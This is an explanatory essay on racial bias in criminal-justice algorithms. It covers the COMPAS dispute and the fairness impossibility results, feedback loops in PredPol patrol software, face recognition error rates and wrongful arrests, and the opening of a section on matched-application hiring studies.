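| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Share of the flagged with a new arrest** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high COMPAS score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

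Northpointe based its answer on the last row. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants whom the score flagged and 59% of the white ones, so a flag predicted rearrest roughly equally well for both groups. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV, and its equality across groups predictive parity. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended the score on the related ground of calibration, finding that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest.

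ProPublica had made one real mistake. Among people they could not follow for two full years, the reporters removed those with no new arrest but kept those who had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only among those who did, so adding extra reoffenders has little effect on either. The mistake did distort PPV, which is calculated from both groups.

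Another possible explanation was that Black defendants had longer criminal records. Chouldechova (2017) tested this with the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The imbalance also persists under the stricter cutoff that some critics thought ProPublica should have used, which counts only high scores as predictions of reoffending.

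### Why both sides' figures could be right

Chouldechova explained the standoff with a short piece of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because correct flags make up a share PPV of the total. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

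FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV, 0.6, and the same false negative rate, 0.35. Half of the first group reoffends, but only 30% of the second does.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffend and flagged (65% of reoffenders) | 390 | 234 |
| Flagged in total (60% of them reoffend) | 650 | 390 |
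| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| **False positive rate** | 43% | 19% |

A harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A more accurate score would wrongly flag fewer harmless people, but the ratio between the groups' false positive rates would stay the same. With a PPV of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, those rates would fall to 10% and about 4%.

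Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 about scores that express a probability. No score can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is strict calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in every group. The second is that the average score of people who do not reoffend is equal across groups. The third is that the average score of people who do reoffend is also equal across groups.

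Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. This gives p = (1 − p)x + py, where x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y is the average score of those who do. Rearranged, this is p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same for every group, the base rate must be the same too, unless the score gives every reoffender 1 and everyone else 0. In that case, the fraction x/(1 − y) becomes zero divided by zero and places no limit on p.

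When base rates differ between groups, no designer can give an imperfect score both equal positive predictive value and equal error rates across those groups. Chouldechova's version of this result would not apply to a score that never flagged anyone wrongly, but nobody has such a score for crime. Human judges face the same limit, because the algebra applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories.

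Different base rates of reoffending explain only part of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, and they do not show that the score was fair. In ProPublica's file, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the score had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the score missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders.

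Designers can also choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level while keeping PPV equal would raise the Black false negative rate to about 70%, so the score would miss most Black reoffenders. In some cases she prefers to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each race, because a modest difference in PPV allows much more balanced error rates. But a court that uses different cutoffs for Black and white defendants is treating people differently because of race.

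The theorems show only that certain statistics conflict, not that fairness itself is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who call the second conclusion "mistaking the map for the territory".

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the minimum were no jail time and the maximum 12 months, then at the rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who will not reoffend would get about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

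Hedden uses a thought experiment to argue that such a difference need not be unfair. Everyone carries a coin labeled with its true bias, and a predictor bases its forecasts on the labels. No predictor could do better. The people are split between two rooms. In room A, 80 people have coins that land heads 75% of the time and 40 have coins that land heads 25% of the time. In room B, 40 people have 75% coins and 80 have 25% coins. The predictor forecasts heads for every 75% coin.

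On average, 50 people in room A will get tails, and the predictor will have predicted heads for 20 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. In room B, 70 people will get tails, and the predictor will have predicted heads for 10 of them, a rate of 14%. The predictor works without using information about which room anyone is in, so it is hard to see how its predictions wrong the people in room A.

This is a good argument against treating unequal false positive rates as unfair by definition, but it is much less helpful as a defence of COMPAS, because it assumes the coins are labelled accurately and the accuracy of defendants' arrest records is part of the dispute. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without making its predictions unreasonably worse for other people. On their view, past injustice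 can give us a reason to care about differences between groups of people that wouldn't matter between rooms, which have no history.

Robert Long also rejects equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, but for a different reason. In his view, fairness requires a decision maker to give equal weight to the risk and harm of error for each group. If wrongful detention harms everyone equally, a court can do this by detaining people above the same level of risk, whatever false positive rates result. If it harms one group more, the court should set a different threshold for that group. High bail, for instance, may do more harm to people with no savings.

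Deborah Hellman replies that error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. A court that sets a cutoff is deciding how many harmless people it will detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person. Hellman compares the ratio of false positives (people wrongly flagged) to false negatives (missed reoffenders) across groups, because a difference may mean that someone has valued the groups' liberty differently. ProPublica's table lists 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5. Among white defendants it lists 349 and 461, a ratio of about 0.8.

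Hellman treats such a difference as only suggestive, because the ratio of wrongful flags to misses also depends on base rates. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 2 in room A (20 wrongful flags to 10 misses) and 0.5 in room B, even though nobody's liberty counts for less in the predictions. The COMPAS ratios are a reason to investigate how the county uses the score, but they do not establish what an investigation would find.

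How a risk score is used matters as much as the ratio of its errors. Sandra Mayson points out that the same errors would look very different if a high score got people help with housing or drug treatment. A false positive would then mean help for someone who did not need it.

### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending had reoffended without being caught.

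Suppose 40 out of every 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime. Police catch 30 of the 40 in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B. The records then show base rates of 30% and 20%, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will rate group A as riskier. An analyst who tests the model's calibration will find nothing wrong, because the test uses the same records. More data of the same kind will not fix the problem, because the label records arrests rather than crimes.

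If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the comparisons made by ProPublica and Northpointe are both unreliable, and the court records cannot show how large the distortion is. Chouldechova's identity still holds, but it then applies to arrests rather than to reoffending.

Police are more likely to catch people in the places they patrol. If software chooses those places and learns from the resulting arrests, it may help create the evidence for its own predictions.

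### How patrol software can learn from itself

The most prominent software of this kind was PredPol, which UCLA professors adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released in 2011. It divided a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and told officers which ones to patrol on each shift. It used the type, place and time of past crimes, but not race. Its predicted crime rate for a square at time t was

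λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier incident, at time tᵢ. θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how fast it fades. A burglary last night therefore raises tonight's prediction much more than one from last year.

The formula counts recorded incidents, which may differ from the crimes committed. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tried to measure the difference in Oakland, California. They combined a simulated population matching the city's demographics with a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area took illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

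Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This stage involved no feedback, so the algorithm was only reproducing the pattern in its data.

Next, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added the extra incidents to the records. The algorithm's predictions of crime became increasingly concentrated in the squares it had already chosen.

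*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the research non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), acknowledges that the comparison with drug use assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. A critic could object that dealers work on particular corners and that police go where residents complain about them. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug use happens. That is correct, but the result does depend on the extra 20%, which Lum and Isaac chose for the simulation and did not observe.

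Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed why a feedback loop can arise even if officers are scrupulously fair. They modelled a city with one officer and two areas as an urn containing a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour. If she finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

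Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of red balls eventually settles, but it is as likely to settle near 90% as near 50%. A few chance draws at the beginning can determine where the officer goes for years. If the urn starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the numbers of past incidents in Oakland's two busiest areas, the share stays close to 62%. The system never corrects this share to 50%, even though the crime rates are equal, because the historical record determines how it collects new evidence.

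Suppose a visit to area A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. With 50 balls of each colour, the next ball added will be black with probability 5.5/(5 + 5.5), or 52.4%. With 60 black balls and 40 red ones, the probability rises to 6.6/(4 + 6.6), or 62.3%. The probability that the next ball added is black is always a little higher than the share of black balls already in the urn, so in the long run area B gets all the patrols, whereas a fair allocation would give it 52.4%.

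The process can be very slow. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls and none are removed, the number of black balls must grow about a hundred billion times before it is ten times the number of red ones. Real software gives less weight to old records, which makes the process much faster. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day, and used Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug incidents, 3.69 in the busiest area and 2.82 in the next. If patrols were divided between the two areas in proportion to incidents, the busiest would get 56.7% of them. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was getting almost all of them.

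So far the urn model has left out crimes that residents report, which reach the police wherever officers are. When reported crimes carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a long-run allocation of about 60% for the busiest area, only three percentage points too high. The danger of a runaway loop is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much smaller for burglary.

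Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the software should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in area B. With equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B become 9 and 9. When the researchers filtered the data given to PredPol's algorithm in this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely from one run to the next.

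### What happened in real cities

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders. Each day between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which had picked them.

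The racial mix of arrests was about the same whether the analyst or the algorithm directed patrols. In the Southwest division, police arrested 1,887 Black people on the analyst's days and 1,818 on the same number of algorithm days. Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division. If the algorithm had led officers to target more minority suspects, some sign of it should have appeared in these figures.

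Inside the squares, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest, for example. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people inside the squares rose from 82 to 182, after adjusting for an unequal number of days in one division. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's squares also had more reported crime, and that arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. That may well justify the extra arrests, but people who live in those squares still had more officers making arrests around them.

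The trial compares an algorithm with a human analyst, so it cannot detect a bias that both share. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Under the urn model, feedback should be weak for such crimes, so the trial does not contradict Lum and Isaac's simulation. Brantingham and colleagues are pessimistic about using the method with arrests or discretionary offences.

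Some police forces used PredPol to predict drug crimes, although the company advised against it. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties, using data that the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. Piscataway, New Jersey, received almost 9,600 predictions of drug crimes.

In 32 of the 38 places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. But the relationship was typically weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 between the number of predictions and the Black population, and −0.26 for the white population. About ten places did not fit the pattern, in some cases because the software targeted shopping-centre car parks in wealthy areas.

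PredPol's chief executive said that people in the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup could not rule this out, because it had no independent measure of crime and did not test whether the predictions came true. Its data show who lived in the targeted areas, but not whether the police would have been wrong to go there.

A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, saying that it would leave the neighbourhoods with the most victims less protected.

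Los Angeles stopped using PredPol's software in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but predictive policing has survived. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still treated it as one of the most debated strategies that shape public safety in America.

Some newer systems pick out people instead of places. According to a 404 Media investigation described on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In an earlier program of this type in Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the office's tools had predicted would commit crimes, and at least a tenth of those people were minors. Feedback is a risk here too,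 because someone deputies visit every week has more chances to be caught doing something.

### What the proofs need from the world

Mathematical models are most powerful against sweeping claims, which a single counterexample can refute. The urn model shows that predictive policing software can send nearly every patrol to one of two similar neighbourhoods, even when its only data is where officers found crime and the officers record it honestly. This refutes PredPol's claim that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

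It is much harder to show that this feedback loop occurred in a particular city, partly because the loop depends on officers going where the software sends them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of PredPol's predictions, though the records may be incomplete. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the departments that gave it arrest data.

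The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, an area with more officers may produce fewer new records, and the software will start to send officers elsewhere. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with typical amounts of patrol under the algorithm's maps, though the estimate was imprecise. Whether more patrols raise or lower recorded crime probably depends on the offence. For example, an officer parked on a street may deter a burglar but still find drugs on someone.

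Researchers could settle much of this with logs of when officers entered each square, how long they stayed and what they recorded there. PredPol collected such logs, but when The Markup requested them from dozens of police agencies, only two provided any, and one of those provided logs covering just two days.

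## Accuracy tests of face recognition and the wrongful arrests

Outsiders can test face recognition much more easily than patrol software, and public laboratories in the United States and Britain have measured the error rates of algorithms that police use. The list of people whom American police have arrested because of a false match is growing, and most of them are Black. Unequal error rates may not fully explain these arrests, since one of the best-documented victims is white and the police made much the same mistakes in his case as in that of a Black man in Detroit.

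### Classifying, verifying and searching

Software can do three different things with a face. In classification, it estimates an attribute such as sex or age without identifying the person. In verification, it compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In a search, it compares one photograph, called the probe, with every picture in a database. Police investigating a crime mostly run searches.

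For verification and search, the software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that these scores are not probabilities. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others one from 300 to 10,000, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the police have the right person.

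Searching is harder than verifying because there are so many chances to be wrong. If two strangers falsely match once in a million comparisons, a search of 100,000 strangers will produce a false match almost 10% of the time. NIST (2022) gives an approximation that also allows for race. For a person from group i who is not in the database,

false positive rate ≈ Σ mᵢⱼ nⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the chance that someone from group i falsely matches someone from group j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database. False matches are usually most common within a group, so a face from a group with many people in the database has more chances to match the wrong one.

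Many investigators use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and an officer looks through them. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on that list is innocent. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who leads NIST's tests, puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Only the officer can prevent a mistaken identification, and the person at risk is someone in the database, not the person in the probe image.

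### Gender Shades and the 2019 NIST report

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made racial gaps in this technology famous, tested how well commercial products classify faces by sex. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. They built a more balanced set from 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, sorted the faces by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use, and tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

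Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). For darker-skinned women, the error rate had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The difference suggests that publicity made the named companies act, although five companies are too few to rule out other explanations. The improvements also show that at least some of the gap was easy to fix.

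Classifying a face by gender, however, is a different task from identifying a person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on verification and search. The test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government databases, and none from video surveillance, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). In verification, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Algorithms from Asian developers did not show such a dramatic gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, Black women had the highest false positive rates, but NIST stressed that some algorithms had no large gap and that these were also among the most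 accurate.

The finding about Asian developers suggests that training data is one cause of the differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photography; a camera may underexpose dark skin, for instance. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, which can happen when developers train an algorithm on too few faces from a group. This partly supports Simone Browne's claim that biometric systems treat the white body as the default, though the default seems to depend on where the developer works.

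### NIST's latest figures

NIST now updates its results continually. Its current search test uses a database of 349,746 people photographed at border crossings. NIST has no record of their ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration, such as the United States. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about Black Americans.

Algorithms still differ greatly. In examples that NIST highlighted in December 2025, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of East European women, and West African women about 19 times. In another example, the rate was no more than three times that of European women.

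These gaps partly reflect the makeup of the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group, NIST's approximation can be used to correct roughly for group size. The gap per comparison is then about 60-fold for East Asian women, which is smaller than the raw figures suggest, and about 50-fold for West African women, which is larger.

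Grother gives a similar example for verification. One algorithm falsely matched two Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men of the same age in about one in 1,550. Yet the top-ranked algorithms have very small gaps in the latest NIST tests, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Whether face recognition is biased, or engineers have fixed the bias, therefore depends on the product.

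### The algorithms British police use

Britain has unusually clear evidence about one face recognition product that its police already use. They can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm used in those searches, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among some 180,000 real custody images. The images included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

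With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results after the laboratory applied one. The hit rate is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other rows give the share of searches that returned someone when the right person was absent.

| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
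| **Hit rate, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positives, white** | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| **False positives, Asian** | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| **False positives, Black** | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
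| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. The multiple is imprecise because the volunteers included only 60 Black women and the white women's rate was close to zero, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Black and white people. At 0.7, the multiple fell to about five, even though most searches for Black women then returned an innocent person. The strictest setting produced no false matches, but the hit rate was lower for Black people (86.9%) than for white people (91.3%).

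Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs' national council raised the match threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

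That fall is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the rate of true matches by only about 8 percentage points. Either most of the lost leads were wrong, or pictures from real crimes score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, so that a strict threshold also discards many correct matches. The first explanation would make the decision to reverse the change very hard to defend. The second would mean the police had to choose between catching more offenders and protecting innocent people, especially Black women.

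The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. But the Home Office says that, at this threshold, over 99% of searches find the right person when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the racial gaps were large. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

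Better software was available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was current. The Home Office bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and planned to introduce it in 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), which used the same photographs, the new algorithm made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds.

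Live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, also depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police uses. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that racial differences in live use were not statistically significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that the differences were significant at 0.58 and 0.56.

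A finding of no significant difference between groups can be weak reassurance when a test produces few errors. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory used video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, the system produced seven false alerts involving three people, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory considered the system equitable at that setting, but seven alerts could hardly have revealed a difference. At 50, the system produced 21 false alerts, none of them for a white volunteer, and the difference was significant. At 40, the false alert rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women. These rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and the laboratory expects about a tenth as many false alerts with a more realistic list of 18,000.

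### How two arrests went wrong

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. According to his later lawsuit, the face recognition search used a poor still from the shop's video in which the thief wore a cap. The search, of a state database, returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. A detective put his picture in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. The lawsuit accused the detective of leaving such weaknesses out of the request for an arrest warrant. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

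Robert Dillon is a white crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024, police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU, which represents him, describes the investigation in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Biometric Update reports that the similarity score was 93%. A restaurant employee then chose his photograph from a line-up.

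According to the ACLU, the police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer. They also did not mention that Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town, or that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found his car near the restaurant. Dillon had to borrow money and pledge his truck to get out of jail. The prosecutor eventually dropped the charges.

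In both cases, the image was poor and the search returned someone who looked like the offender, which is all a search can be relied on to do. The more serious failure came at the line-up. Police normally suspect someone because of a tip or a fingerprint, so a witness who recognises him adds new evidence. Here they suspected each man because software had picked him from a large database for his resemblance to the person in the picture. When a witness then chose him over five or so people who had not been picked for their resemblance, the police counted this as further evidence, though it mostly confirmed the resemblance they already knew about.

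The warrant was the last chance to catch the mistake. The police already had facts that pointed away from Dillon, so a judge who knew them might well have refused to sign it. The same is true in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Video showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

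### Whether better software would be enough

Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames police practice for wrongful arrests and suggests that more cases like Dillon's could weaken the argument that the technology is biased. It is right about police practice. Dillon's case shows that careless police work can turn a false match into an arrest whatever the suspect's race, and an algorithm with equal error rates would not have protected him. But one white victim does not show that Black people face the same risk as white people.

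The good results also come from the best algorithms and clear photographs, and police may have neither. The Florida system that matched Dillon is one of the oldest in American law enforcement, and 263 local departments were using it in mid-2022. It runs algorithms from Idemia, the company whose product made no errors in the British test, but it may have used a different version, and the picture of the suspect was different from those in the test. Grother warns that very low-resolution images can cause the software to give the wrong person a high score, as well as to miss the right one.

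Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigator must both check every match and look for other evidence, but the laboratory did not test whether those checks work. Grother thinks people are far worse than current algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, untrained or rushed. When the culprit is not in the database, a good algorithm may make the officer's job harder because it finds a closer lookalike.

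Even if an algorithm has the same false match rate for every group, innocent people from one group can be more likely to become suspects because a larger share of them is in the police database. Suppose a city has 800,000 residents from group A and 200,000 from group B. Police have photographs of 40,000 people from each group, because they have arrested a much larger share of group B. Two strangers from the same group falsely match once in a million comparisons, whichever group it is, and people from different groups never match. If the police run 500 searches for each group and none of the culprits is in the database, the expected number of false matches is 20 in each group (500 × 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000). That is one for every 40,000 residents of group A and one for every 10,000 of group B, so an innocent resident of group B is four times as likely to become a suspect.

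British figures suggest that this worry is realistic. Black people make up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales but about 9.6% of the arrests that the National Physical Laboratory counted among Asian, Black and white people. The laboratory estimated the racial mix of the top candidates in searches for people not in the database, assuming that the probes had the same racial mix as those arrests. Black people would make up 14% of these wrong top candidates with no threshold and 25% with a threshold of 0.7.

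The threshold seems to make things worse for Black people, but only as a proportion. Without it, every such search returns someone, so 100 searches put 14 innocent Black people at the top of a list. With it, only 13 of the 100 searches return anyone, and about three of those 13 top candidates are Black. A police force that judged fairness only by each group's share of the errors would reject a change that made innocent people of every race safer. (The laboratory's database held equal numbers from each group, so the shares would be different in a real one.)

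The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. If so, replacing the software removes only one source of racial inequality. A high match threshold would protect many innocent people, and a rule against line-ups based on a match alone would protect more, but neither would change whom the police photograph.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

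The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented cases as of March. Neither number is a good estimate of the total. A suspect may never learn that software picked him, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence will not usually appear on such a list. Journalists and civil rights lawyers may also look harder for Black victims than for white ones, or find victims more easily in some cities than in others.

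Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate, because the United States has no national count of face recognition searches or of the arrests that followed a match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5 percent of the total if police had made 1,000 such arrests, but 0.015 percent if they had made 100,000. Nor would the list alone show whether errors were more frequent for Black people. If four-fifths of the arrests that followed searches were of Black suspects, most of the people on the list would be Black even if the algorithm and the police erred equally often for every race.

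Britain has a partial count of face recognition searches but almost no data on the harm caused by false matches. Police ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests as a result, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. Forces could find out by recording, for every search, the race of the person in the probe image, the match threshold, what the officer did next and whether the match was correct.

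## Language models tested with matched applications

Researchers can test face recognition on photographs of people whose identity they know, but hiring has no comparable record of who deserved the job. Matched applications let researchers measure how much a name matters without such a record.

### The test on human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the best-known experiment with matched applications. They sent résumés instead of actors, partly because actors know the purpose of a study and may change their behavior to suit it. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They took distinctively Black and white first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped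 names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not associate with Black applicants. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and each pair had one Black name and one white name.

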